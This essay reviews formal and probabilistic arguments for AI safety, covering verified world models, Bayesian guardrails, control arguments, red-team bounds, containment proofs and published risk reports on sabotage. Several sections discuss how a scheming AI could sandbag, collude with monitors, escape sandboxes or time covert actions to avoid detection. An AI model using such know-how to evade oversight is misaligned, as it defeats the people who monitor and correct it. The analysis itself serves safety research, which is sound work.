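A mathematical proof of safety establishes its result outright for the mathematical object it describes. The claim that a real robot won't hit anything also needs modelling assumptions about the brakes, the floor and the sensors. Compact proofs of a network's accuracy need few such assumptions, because they concern only the network's answers to a known set of inputs. A proof that an AI system won't cause harm has to include a description of the world, because harm happens after the system gives its answer.

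### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful AI systems, and that developers should have to provide quantitative guarantees. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system, or each of its outputs, against the specification and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. The AI system itself can remain a black box, because no output takes effect until the verifier approves it.

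Checking a finished proof is easy. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it, so nobody has to understand the proof or trust its author, which could be another AI system. The remaining doubts are about whether the objects in the proof match the real ones.

| Component | What it has to get right | How a valid proof could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
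| World model | Every effect that matters to the specification | The floor is wetter than the engineers assumed |
| Safety specification | What people would count as harm | The robot avoids every obstacle but parks in front of a fire exit |
| Verifier | The system that is actually running | The hospital installs an update that the proof doesn't cover |

Even formally verified software may not behave as its proof describes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into such systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

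"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component of its framework on a scale. World models range from none at all, through simulators learned by a neural network, to descriptions formally verified against the laws of physics. The top grade goes to specifications that hold in every possible world and so need no world model. Translating a program into another language comes close to this, because a verifier can prove that the new program always does the same as the old one, given assumptions about permitted inputs and what attackers can do.

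Dalrymple and colleagues sort verifiers into eleven levels and consider only the top three to provide strong guarantees. But their definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows asymptotic guarantees, which hold only as computing time grows without limit. A company has to stop computing at some point, and an asymptotic guarantee doesn't bound the error at that point.

Specifications are hardest to write for systems in open-ended settings. "Harm" is vague, so engineers often substitute something they can measure. The substitute may match people's judgement in normal situations but fail once an AI system optimises for it. World models can fail in the same way. An AI system that searches thousands of plans for the best one that passes verification may choose a plan that passes only because the world model is wrong. A world model's low error rate on ordinary actions is therefore weak evidence that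 it is accurate about the actions such a system would choose.

### Whether anyone can write the world model

Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone can describe physical and social settings accurately enough. NASA engineers used formal verification on a computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could rule out design errors for every permitted input, but they had no proof that a transistor wouldn't fail or that the rover would land safely.

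Biology is much harder to describe. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, researchers would have to simulate years of activity in a body of about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell engineered to be simple. Social effects may be harder still. A chatbot's answer could be harmless to the person who asked but mislead thousands of others after someone posts it out of context. Developers can't know in advance whose reactions to model. AI can help people write proofs faster, but those proofs would still depend on the same premises.

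Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can allow a set of possible behaviours rather than being exact, but the verifier then has to show that the specification holds for all of them. For example, the robot's engineers could assume only that braking reduces its speed by at least 2 metres per second each second. The robot would then have to start braking 4.5 metres from an obstacle. This would make it slower on dry floors, but the proof would cover dry, damp and wet floors, though not icy ones.

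A world model can also include the chance that it is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe according to the world model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the per-step error rate ε is at most one in a million, a 1,000-step plan has at least a 99.9% chance of being safe. If ε is one in a thousand, that lower bound falls to 37%. The proof doesn't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it from other evidence, and the estimate has to hold for the actions the AI system actually picks. At the higher error rate, verifying ten steps at a time raises the bound to 99% for each ten-step period, but over 100 periods it falls back to 37% unless something catches the errors between periods.

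This is one reason that Dalrymple and colleagues want to monitor the system while it runs, and to hand control to a trustworthy backup if the world model seems wrong. The robot could measure its deceleration every time it brakes. If that fell below 2 metres per second squared, it could slow to 1 metre per second, from which it could stop within 1.1 metres even on ice that cut its deceleration to 0.5. This works if the first slip happens in an empty corridor, but if it happens at full speed with a patient ahead, the robot needs 16.4 metres to stop and the warning comes too late. Monitoring therefore helps only with errors that can be detected before they cause harm.

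A more general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing these assumptions down is useful because a regulator can then challenge them, but it doesn't make them any more likely to be true.

The other reply is that AI systems can seriously threaten humanity only if they can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. I don't find this convincing. An AI system needs only one plan that works and can correct mistakes along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try. The system's knowledge might also be in a form that no person could audit.

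### Where a cautious world model helps

A conservative world model works best when harm has to pass through a physical bottleneck that engineers understand, such as braking distance, voltage or access to a computer. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens. Proving that a synthesiser can't make anything on a list requires a much simpler world model than proving that it can't make anything harmful.

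The critics have the better argument about harm that depends on how people react. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. But if the set includes everything a reader might do after seeing a chatbot's message, it includes a terrible reaction to every message, and the verifier has to reject them all. To approve any message, the developers must rule out some reactions, which requires the accurate understanding of psychology that the set was meant to make unnecessary.

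New pathogens are somewhere in between. Defenders of the approach point out that a screening system could reject the DNA of any virus with a protein that might help it enter a human cell, which wouldn't require simulating a whole body. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that may be acceptable. The guarantee would still depend on biologists knowing every route into a cell and on the check never missing a match. It wouldn't cover toxins, which can do harm without a virus entering a cell.

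An AI system's escape from human control could involve both kinds of hazard. Engineers can describe the network over which a system might copy itself, but they have no comparable description of how it might persuade an operator to help.

### Keeping several theories at once

If nobody can write one reliable world model, an alternative is to keep several and be careful about which to believe. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' estimates of an action's risk can understate it, because the wrong theories can outweigh the correct one. Using the highest estimate never understates the risk, but an absurd theory can then block every action. The paper proposes using the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

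Plausibility here means posterior weight. Each theory starts with a prior weight. After each observation, the system multiplies each theory's current weight by the probability the theory assigned to that observation, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

Suppose an AI system controls a pump with a faulty valve, and a sensor gives high or low readings. The system is considering a restart, and its rule is to refuse any action with more than a 5% chance of harm. It has three theories with equal prior weights, and the first four readings are all high.

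| Theory | Chance of a high reading | Chance that a restart causes harm | Weight after four high readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve stuck open | 80% | 1% | 86.5% |
| Valve oscillating | 50% | 30% | 13.2% |
| Valve stuck closed | 20% | 1% | 0.3% |

Suppose the valve is really oscillating, and the four high readings were a one-in-16 coincidence. The weighted average of the three harm estimates is 4.8%, so a system that relied on the average would restart the pump and run a 30% risk of harm.

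The cautious rule ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 1.6%, the system keeps "stuck open" and "oscillating" and drops "stuck closed". The highest estimate among the two it keeps is 30%, so the system refuses to restart.

### Why the observations need not be independent

The rule fails if the true theory loses so much weight that the system drops it. Bengio and colleagues prove that this is unlikely. Let w be the true theory's current weight, p(z) the probability that it gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the weighted average of the probabilities from all the theories. After z, the true theory's weight is w × p(z)/m(z), so 1/w changes by a factor of m(z)/p(z). Since z really does occur with probability p(z), the average factor is

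Σ p(z) × m(z)/p(z) = Σ m(z) = 1.

If the true theory rules out some observations, the average is at most 1. So 1/w doesn't grow on average, just as a gambler's money doesn't in a fair game. Ville's inequality, which also limits the gambler's winnings in sequential tests, implies that 1/w has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever growing twentyfold. So with at least 95% probability, the true theory's weight never falls below a twentieth of its prior weight.

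In the pump example, the guarantee holds if α is set just below 1.67%, which is a twentieth of one third. With at least 95% probability, the system then keeps the true theory at every step and never underestimates the risk of any action. Nine high readings in a row would push the true theory's weight down to 1.4%, below α, and break the guarantee, but an oscillating valve starts with nine high readings only once in 512 runs.

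The calculation still holds when p(z) depends on everything that has happened so far, including the AI system's own actions. This matters because an agent's choices affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent and identically distributed.

Bengio and colleagues also give a rule for independent and identically distributed data. It picks the theory with the largest product of weight and estimated harm, and uses that theory's harm estimate. Once the system has seen enough data, the estimate is never below the true risk, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. After eight high readings, this rule would pick the "stuck open" theory and estimate the risk at 1%. The sequential rule would still include the "oscillating" theory, which has a weight of 2.3%, and block the restart.

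### Removing the true theory

Both rules require the true theory to be on the list with some prior weight. Suppose the engineers never thought of an oscillating valve, and gave "stuck open" and "stuck closed" a weight of one half each. Under both theories the risk of a restart is 1%, so the cautious rule also gives 1%, but the true risk is 30%. More data won't fix this, because a theory that starts with no weight can never gain any.

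The system also won't necessarily become less certain. Each high reading multiplies the odds in favour of "stuck open" by four, and each low reading divides them by four. After 55 high readings and 45 low ones, the system would assign "stuck open" about a million times the probability of "stuck closed". A later run of low readings could reverse this. Bengio and colleagues prove that, for theories arranged like these, the weights almost surely swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever.

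A monitor could detect this particular mistake. A stuck valve would give about 20 or about 80 high readings in 100, and only about one test in 70 million would come as close to 50 as this one did. The assumption that the list contains the true theory would then be conditional and checkable.

The engineers might instead have thought of an oscillating valve but wrongly believed that restarting the pump was safe. Their theory would predict the readings perfectly, so they could not use the readings to detect the error in its harm estimate. In this case, they could not check the assumption until someone restarted the pump or found other evidence about the danger. If the list included both the safe and dangerous versions of the oscillation theory, the readings would never change the ratio of their weights. The cautious rule would probably keep the dangerous version if that version had enough prior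 weight.

Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar pair of theories, one about when harm occurs and one about when a sensor records it. These theories make the same predictions until the recording fails. A system that keeps both theories and counts tampering with the sensor as harm could try never to tamper with it.

### What caution costs

The required α depends on the true theory's prior weight, which nobody knows, so the engineers have to assume a minimum. With a thousand equally weighted theories, a 95% guarantee would require an α below 0.005%. If the theories are computer programs and each extra bit halves the prior weight, a true theory only 100 bits long would require an α of about 4 × 10⁻³². The system would then keep almost every theory that the data hadn't ruled out, and any useful action would probably be dangerous according to at least one of them.

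Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulated game with 1,024 possible patterns of reward. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 turns, and the game exploded if a reward was too high. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail based on the average risk, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

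The bound also covers only one action at a time. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of causing an explosion, has a 93% chance of causing at least one.

A real system couldn't calculate the exact weights of all the theories it might need. It would probably use a neural network to estimate them, and the theorem doesn't cover the network's errors. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the risk that the agent learns to exploit those errors.

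### An argument with a fallback

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a neural network only approximates the ideal weights. It describes a predictor that estimates the probability of statements about the world. Most of the predictor's training data take the form "this person said X" instead of "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people say without imitating them. Its training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, which is meant to avoid giving it goals of its own.

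A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of a chosen harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. However, training might produce a predictor that underestimates harm in exactly the cases where the guardrail depends on it.

This worry disappears in the limit of unlimited training. The ideal predictor gives the exact Bayesian posterior, which is the result of correctly updating the prior on all the training data. With enough computing power, the trained predictor approaches this ideal, and the risk of using it approaches the risk of using the ideal one.

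That result rests on two premises. One is accuracy, meaning that training converges on the posterior for the questions that matter. The paper supports this partly with theorems and partly with informal arguments, such as one that the predictor will interpret ordinary language as people intend.

The other premise, guardrail adequacy, is that the ideal predictor's guardrail keeps the total risk over a whole deployment below an acceptable limit. A threshold for each answer doesn't ensure this, because small increases in risk can add up. If each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01, then 1,000 answers multiply the odds by about 22,000, which turns a risk of one in a million into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to check or assume this premise for each kind of harm and each deployment.

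### A bound for every training step

Real training stops long before the limit, so Bengio and colleagues also prove a result for every training step. They group predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. Let C be the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. At every step, the chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor is then at most

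C × R.

The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share is at most R before training, and training multiplies it by at most C, so it is at most CR afterward. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it is also at most CR. For example, if one in a billion predictors in the worst band is dangerous at the start, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

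The theorem formally assumes only that C is finite, a condition called no large enrichment. This is a very weak requirement, since some finite C always exists when the number of bands is limited. If C is a billion in the example, the theorem is still true, but it shows only that the chance is at most 100%. The result is useful only if C × R is small, which the paper argues but does not prove.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a mental-health chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 answers to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only as an illustration. But a predictor that underestimated psychological harm in general would make all 10,000 mistakes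 for a single reason, and the share of such predictors could be close to 1%.

The argument for C being small is that training never rewards harmful effects, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It might still favour them indirectly, if they share some feature that training does select for.

Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow band. Failing to find any would be weak evidence that R is tiny, because even a random sample of 3,000 predictors with no dangerous ones would only bound the dangerous share at about 0.1%. Random networks also almost never have a low loss, so researchers can't easily sample the low-loss bands, which matter most.

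Bengio and colleagues tell readers who reject the enrichment premise that they can still rely on the limit result, which doesn't use it. This is an unusually helpful way to present a safety argument, because sceptical readers can see which conclusion they can still accept. The same approach works for the other premises.

| If a reader rejects | What remains |
|---|---|
| A small C or a small R | The system is acceptably safe in the limit of unlimited training |
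| Convergence on the posterior | The bound for every training step, if C × R is small |
| Guardrail adequacy | No useful result, because even the ideal predictor may be dangerous |
| That the posterior recognises the real hazards | Both results, but only for risk as the posterior estimates it |

The limit result is a weaker fallback because it doesn't show how close any actual training run has come to the ideal, so a company couldn't use it alone to justify releasing a particular system. Rejecting guardrail adequacy weakens the safety argument more than the algebra alone implies. The bound for every step would still hold, but predictors close to a dangerous ideal would probably be dangerous too, which could push R close to 1.

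The last row matters even to a reader who accepts everything else, because both results measure danger by the ideal posterior's estimates. If the training data contain no sign that a certain chemical is poisonous, the ideal predictor may give it a low probability of harm, and a trained predictor that gives the same estimate will count as safe. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data are good enough to reveal the hazards that matter. They also exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data. A company that used this argument would need separate evidence on each of these points.

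## Safeguards meant to hold whatever the AI system intends

An AI system that hides its abilities or aims can undermine arguments based on tests, capability evaluations or interpretability. Some safety arguments avoid this problem by assuming that the system wants to cause harm, and claim that the safeguards around it would stop it anyway. Engineers already design machines this way. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives the example of a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise.

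Safety engineers call this a control argument, and it has become more attractive as AI systems have improved. In 2025 Google DeepMind thought it could still argue that its systems were unable to cause severe harm even if they tried, but its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warned that this kind of argument "may stop applying soon". In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues think arguments from inability will probably no longer work for the most capable systems. A control argument can in principle still hold as systems become more capable, and it doesn't require knowing what the system intends.

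### The worst case as a maximum

Let a strategy s be a complete rule for what the system does in every situation it might meet. Let H(s) be the probability that it causes harm during the deployment if it follows s with the safeguards running. If S is the set of all possible strategies and h is the highest acceptable risk, the claim is

max over s in S of H(s) ≤ h.

Intentions don't appear in the formula, because a well-meaning system also follows some strategy in S.

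A red team tests the claim by trying a finite number of strategies, s₁ to sₖ. These all belong to S, so

max(H(s₁), …, H(sₖ)) ≤ max over s in S of H(s).

The tests therefore give a lower bound on the worst case. One tested strategy with a risk above h refutes the claim, but even if every tested strategy has a risk below h, an untested one could still succeed every time. Further tests can raise the lower bound, but they can't produce an upper bound unless they cover every strategy.

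Suppose there are 10,000 strategies, of which ten always cause harm and the rest never do. A red team picks 520 at random and tries each once. It has a 59% chance of missing all ten. If it does, it can correctly report a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the share of strategies that cause harm, since the true share is 0.1%. This bound would be reassuring if the system chose its strategy at random, but a system that can find one of the ten will cause harm every time.

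Researchers ran into this problem when studying small, deliberate changes to an input that make a classifier fail. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) notes that the worst failure near a given input is only a lower bound on the worst failure anywhere. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes defences that stopped every known attack and then failed against stronger ones. The paper instead calculates an upper bound that covers every attack of a limited size, though only for small networks and one input at a time.

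That paper also warns against training a classifier to minimise the lower bound, because training can favour solutions where the bound is far below the true risk. A company that patches its safeguards until the red team can't think of any more attacks faces a similar problem. The worst recorded result falls to zero, but the real worst case may not have changed.

### When a test can give an upper bound

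The system may not be able to find the worst strategy in S. Call the most harmful strategy that it can find s*. If the red team has found one at least as harmful, then

H(s*) ≤ max(H(s₁), …, H(sₖ)).

The chance of harm from the red team's best strategy is an upper bound on the risk from the system, provided the testers are at least as capable as the system at finding weak points. Suppose that chance is 1.5%. With the same test results, the risk is 3% if the system can find a strategy twice as effective, and 15% if it can find one ten times as effective.

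These figures have to cover the whole deployment, because small risks add up over repeated attempts.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls red-teaming effective at finding vulnerabilities, which is enough to establish a lower bound. A test that finds none is much harder to interpret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the outcome can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive and how many rounds they run. The UK AI Security Institute has found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that one type of search took 40 times as much expert time on one system as on another released six months earlier. A team that stopped early could have wrongly reported that the newer system's safeguards held.

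Testers can also use the AI system itself as the attacker. In what Google DeepMind calls a control evaluation, a red team trains or prompts the system to attempt a stand-in for the real harm. This makes the capability premise more plausible, because the attacker has the same knowledge and skills as the system the safeguards must contain. But the company has to assume the system tried its hardest, and OpenAI's experiments with Astra show how hard it can be to detect sandbagging. Kaur's limit on what a clean result can prove also applies to automated and adaptive red-teaming.

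### Premises that companies should state

When the adversaries are people, a company can often support the capability premise with ordinary records. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers novices who might misuse an AI system, with the premise that the red team's members are more competent on average than those novices and have competitive resources and good incentives. The supporting evidence includes the members' technical credentials, large payments for success and access to at least as much information as a novice would have. Hiring experts can't provide the same assurance against an AI system that is more capable than any available expert.

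Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. Under one criterion, companies should state the assumptions behind their measures against loss of control, such as that no sandbagging has gone undetected and that the system's chain of thought is faithful, meaning it reflects the reasoning behind the system's actions. They should also stress-test these assumptions and report the results with confidence levels. Stelling and colleagues suggest two more assumptions for Google DeepMind's proposal to monitor written reasoning automatically: that the red team has enough expertise, and that the monitor doesn't collude with the system it watches.

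This table combines the premises from the two documents with evidence that could count against them.

| Premise | Evidence that could count against it |
|---|---|
| The red team is at least as good as the adversary at finding weak points | Another team finds a worse failure |
| The red team has the information, resources and incentives that the adversary would have | Contracts and access records show a gap |
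| The AI system did its best when told to attack | Better elicitation produces a stronger attack |
| The chain of thought is faithful | The system leaves out a cause that researchers planted |
| The monitor doesn't collude with the system | The monitor ignores violations that it reports when another system commits them |
| The safeguards in use are at least as strong as those tested, and stay in place | Configuration records show a difference |

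Someone with access to the company's records can check the second and last premises fairly directly. The three premises about the AI system and its monitor are harder to check, because a system that behaves differently under investigation could pass and still violate them later.

Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on stating their assumptions. Google DeepMind had the highest score, 50%, for acknowledging that its safety cases need assumptions, although it didn't list them in full. The scores cover only the companies' policies, and a company might state its assumptions elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company had set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Without a threshold, the worst-case claim has no value for h, so no test result could refute it.

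### Proving a limit for every sequence of actions

Moon and Varshney obtain an upper bound without relying on a red team. They verify the agentic framework, the ordinary software that carries out an AI system's requests to read files or use tools. The AI system is only a source of requests in the proof, which has to cover every request the interface accepts, in any order.

Suppose the framework is in state q when it receives action a. It produces an event e, such as opening a file, and moves to state q′. A policy Π(q, a, e, q′) defines which steps are allowed. The proof uses a detailed description of the framework and a simpler one, which start in matching states. The theorem has two premises:

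1. In the simple description, every step satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions arrives.
2. Every step in the detailed description has a matching step in the simple one, with the same action and a corresponding event. If the simple step satisfies its policy, the detailed step satisfies its own.

The two premises imply that every step in the detailed description satisfies the policy, whatever AI system supplies the actions. The proof is by induction: the two descriptions start in matching states, and by the second premise they still match after each step. Every run of the detailed description therefore has a counterpart in the simple one, where violations are impossible by the first premise.

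Within the detailed description, the probability of a forbidden event is therefore zero whatever strategy the AI system follows. Testing could not establish this, because even an interface with only four actions allows about 10³⁰ sequences of 50 actions.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small agentic framework. Under their policy, an agent can read files only inside its workspace, use only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. The framework rejects any request for a file outside the workspace. The proof-checking program Dafny confirmed both premises, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the framework.

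Applying the theorem to a real deployment also requires that everything the agent can do to the outside world pass through the verified interface and appear in the proof as an event. Moon and Varshney call this premise effect exclusivity. Dafny can't check it, because it depends on how the company has installed the software.

### What the theorem leaves out

If an agent can reach the internet without going through the framework, the theorem doesn't limit what it does there. Side channels, timing, operating system bugs and hardware faults are also outside the proof. seL4, an operating system kernel with machine-checked security proofs, has the same problem. *What the Proofs Assume* states that seL4's hardware description omits some channels through which information can flow. The proof that secrets don't leak is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the description, which exclude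 timing.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes formal guarantees as holding "under all possible conditions", though it accepts that they can't eliminate every risk. A more accurate phrase would be "under all conditions that the proof models". *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) states this limit more clearly for its own guarantee, which treats the AI agent as untrusted. The guarantee holds only if the agent can't bypass the trusted software or change the official policies, and it doesn't establish that anything the agent says is true.

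The company also has to trust the tools that produced the proof. In Moon and Varshney's system, these include Dafny, its compiler and the code that converts the AI system's output into typed actions. Further verification can shorten this list. On some hardware, seL4's users no longer have to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool verifies its output. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the results of automated reasoning software. Users still had to trust kernels, compilers, a few parsers and the specifications, which the paper describes as the best use of human attention.

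A bad specification can pass both formal verification and quality checks. Moon and Varshney used AI to write the formal descriptions and policies from a template. One of their test agents took a kind of sensitive action for which the template had no field. When the AI writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the action unrecorded. A rule that every recorded action must be permitted is automatically true if nothing is recorded, so the Dafny verifier accepted the proof. The specification also passed three quality checks, including one that plants an error and requires the proof to fail. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety rule applies to at least one situation that can occur.

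Even a complete policy doesn't prevent harm through permitted actions. An agent that may email customers can lie to them without breaking a rule about whom it may email. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee. Their proof doesn't describe what happens after an event leaves the interface, so it needs fewer premises than a world-model proof but can't show that a permitted email is harmless. Blocking actions also can't force an agent to report a fault it has detected.

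The guarantee is strongest when the interface is narrow, as in the earlier example of a payment system with a spending cap. If one permitted action is "run any command", the proof may still be valid but will rule out very little.

As Moon and Varshney argue, their theorem holds however capable AI systems become, because it depends on ordinary code. But a gap in effect exclusivity becomes more dangerous as systems get better at finding gaps, and AI systems have already escaped from environments that were supposed to isolate them. Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox, which restricts the whole process from below, and reviewing the small amount of code at the boundary.

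### Eighteen defeaters in one safety case

Barrett and colleagues set out the premises of a control argument within a full safety case. They imagine a company, RobotCorp, that wants to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work alongside people. The top claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm from three months of use is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm includes any death, or a loss above $10 million, over the lifetime of the robots. They allow half of this risk for human malice, a quarter for mistakes, and a quarter (1 in 40,000) for scheming.

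RobotCorp's first draft used a Google DeepMind argument that assumed a company's oversight works as well on an AI system as on its employees. Barrett and colleagues withdrew this assumption because it included no quantity that could be tested by measurement. They instead assumed that code checks will catch at least a share E of harmful changes made by a specified adversary. This adversary writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and can read the whole review process, but can't alter the checking environment or its records.

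The case lists 18 defeaters. One is superseded and the other 17 are unresolved. Six of them show the range:

| Claim under attack | Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight works as well on AI systems as on people | AI systems differ in speed and volume of output | Superseded | Low |
| An agent under oversight needs great stealth to cause harm | It may act faster than the overseers can respond | Unresolved | High |
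| Four properties of the code checks are enough together | They may share a way of failing | Open | High |
| Tests show that the agent lacks the ability to scheme | It may recognise the tests and adjust | Open | High, but only for the inability argument |
| The risk is below 1 in 10,000 | Nobody has derived the figure | Open | Moderate |
| The company has identified all residual risks | Using the agent may change how employees behave | Open | High, and more evidence can't resolve it |

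The fourth defeater shows why assuming the worst is appealing. It seriously weakens an argument that the agent is unable to scheme, but the control argument already assumes that the agent will try to scheme.

The third premise matters because RobotCorp relies on several layers of protection. Suppose the agent makes one attempt, the code checks miss it with a probability of 1 in 200, and the robot's physical limits fail to prevent harm with the same probability. If the failures are independent, the risk is 1 in 40,000, which equals the allowance for scheming. If the same attempts defeat both layers, the risk is 1 in 200. RobotCorp plans to measure whether its checking tools miss the same things, so it can at least partly check the premise.

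Barrett and colleagues say that replacing the oversight assumption cancelled four earlier defeaters, including the worry that an agent could outwit human reviewers. The new claim doesn't require reviewers to be better coders than the agent, but measuring E still depends on the skill of the testers. RobotCorp would plant harmful changes and count how many the checks catch. If the people who write those changes are less skilled than the stated adversary, the measured E may be too high.

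The claim also applies only to a particular version of the AI system, with particular software and permissions. After any change, the agent may propose code but can't add it to the product until RobotCorp has repeated the evaluation. This rule makes sense because a more capable system may find strategies its predecessor couldn't. Similarly, a customer who buys the AI system without its developer's safeguards can't rely on the developer's control argument.

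RobotCorp is fictional, and most of the evidence in its safety case is still "to be gathered". The case supports continuing to fund the safety work, but not deployment. A defeater outside the list of 18 is that only company policy keeps the agent away from the safety case and the review process. A verified framework could enforce that restriction for every action the agent might request, provided the agent had no other way to reach them. The agent would still be allowed to submit code, so RobotCorp would still depend on tests to decide whether the code was safe.

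## What published company risk reports rest on

RobotCorp is fictional, but in 2026 Anthropic published three real arguments of this kind about its own AI systems. The *Risk Report* (2026), from February, focuses on Claude Opus 4.6. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from April, covers Claude Mythos Preview, a significantly more capable system. A second full report, from August, covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2.

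All three deal with sabotage, in which an AI system uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might falsify safety research or plant a weakness in code that a later system could exploit. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" in February, "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April, and "low" in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that these terms have strict definitions. Two readers could both accept a rating of "very low" even if one takes it to mean 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a million.

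### Six claims and their labels

The February argument has four main claims. Anthropic says its training is unlikely to produce "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful goals that a system pursues consistently across many situations. Its assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals. It thinks the system is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment. It also argues that Opus 4.6 is too weak at long plans, and at reasoning without writing it down, to do ambitious harm under the company's monitoring and security. Anthropic doesn't consider any of the first three claims sufficient alone.

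Many smaller claims support the main ones. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, someone who worked on Anthropic's 2025 pilot report recalls that the team defended a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. The table lists six small claims from the February report.

| Claim | Main evidence | Assumption that links them | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessment found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals | Simulated scenarios, interpretability work, monitored use | The records are complete and honest | Established outright |
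| Opus 4.6 could not have hidden such goals | Weak results on tests of covert action, occasional slips | It showed its real ability | Conditional and uncheckable |
| It is unlikely to have such goals, because earlier systems showed no sign of them | Experience with earlier systems | Dangerous systems would have shown signs, and the new one is similar | Conditional; only the similarity is partly checkable |
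| Its training tasks don't reward power-seeking | An AI grader gave no task more than 18 points out of 100 | The grader recognises such rewards | Conditional and checkable |
| Monitoring would probably catch repeated sabotage | Sampled monitoring, code review | Attempts occur where the monitors look | Conditional and checkable, unless the system can predict the gaps |
| Eight pathways are enough to represent the risk | Anthropic's own analysis of threats | No important route is missing | Conditional and uncheckable |

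None of the six is guaranteed by design, although Anthropic could bring parts of some of them closer to a guarantee. For instance, people could regrade a random sample of the training tasks, which would put an error margin on the AI grader's scores. Anthropic left out the small minority of tasks on which the grader failed to run, and treating those as harmless is a separate assumption.

The 2025 report had nine pathways, the February report eight and the April update six, because Anthropic left out risks from outside use of a system that few customers could access. These changes may all be reasonable, but they show that the list depends on judgement. Mowshowitz objects that explaining how the company has dealt with eight listed dangers gives little information about an unlisted one, since the company designed its responses with those eight in mind.

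### Whether the system could hide its goals

Finding no evidence that a system has dangerous goals supports the claim that it has none only if the system couldn't have hidden them. To test this, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 an ordinary task and told it to also complete a second, suspicious task without attracting attention. The model succeeded 18% of the time when it could write out its reasoning where a monitor could read it, and 16% of the time without written reasoning. Anthropic infers that a system with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught".

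This inference is reasonable for a system that acts often. If each attempt has an 18% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that five in a row succeed is about 1 in 5,300. But a single attempt succeeds almost one time in five. The 18% is also an average over tasks, and a system that could recognise easy opportunities might do much better by waiting for them.

In a second test, Anthropic tried to measure a closely related skill, which is misbehaving so rarely that the behaviour would never appear in testing but would appear at least once in a large deployment. The company judged that its elicitation had clearly been inadequate and had little confidence in the results. The February report therefore has no usable measurement of the skill that matters most for this claim. Anthropic acknowledges that the first test isn't strong evidence either, partly because the company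 didn't train the system specifically for the task.

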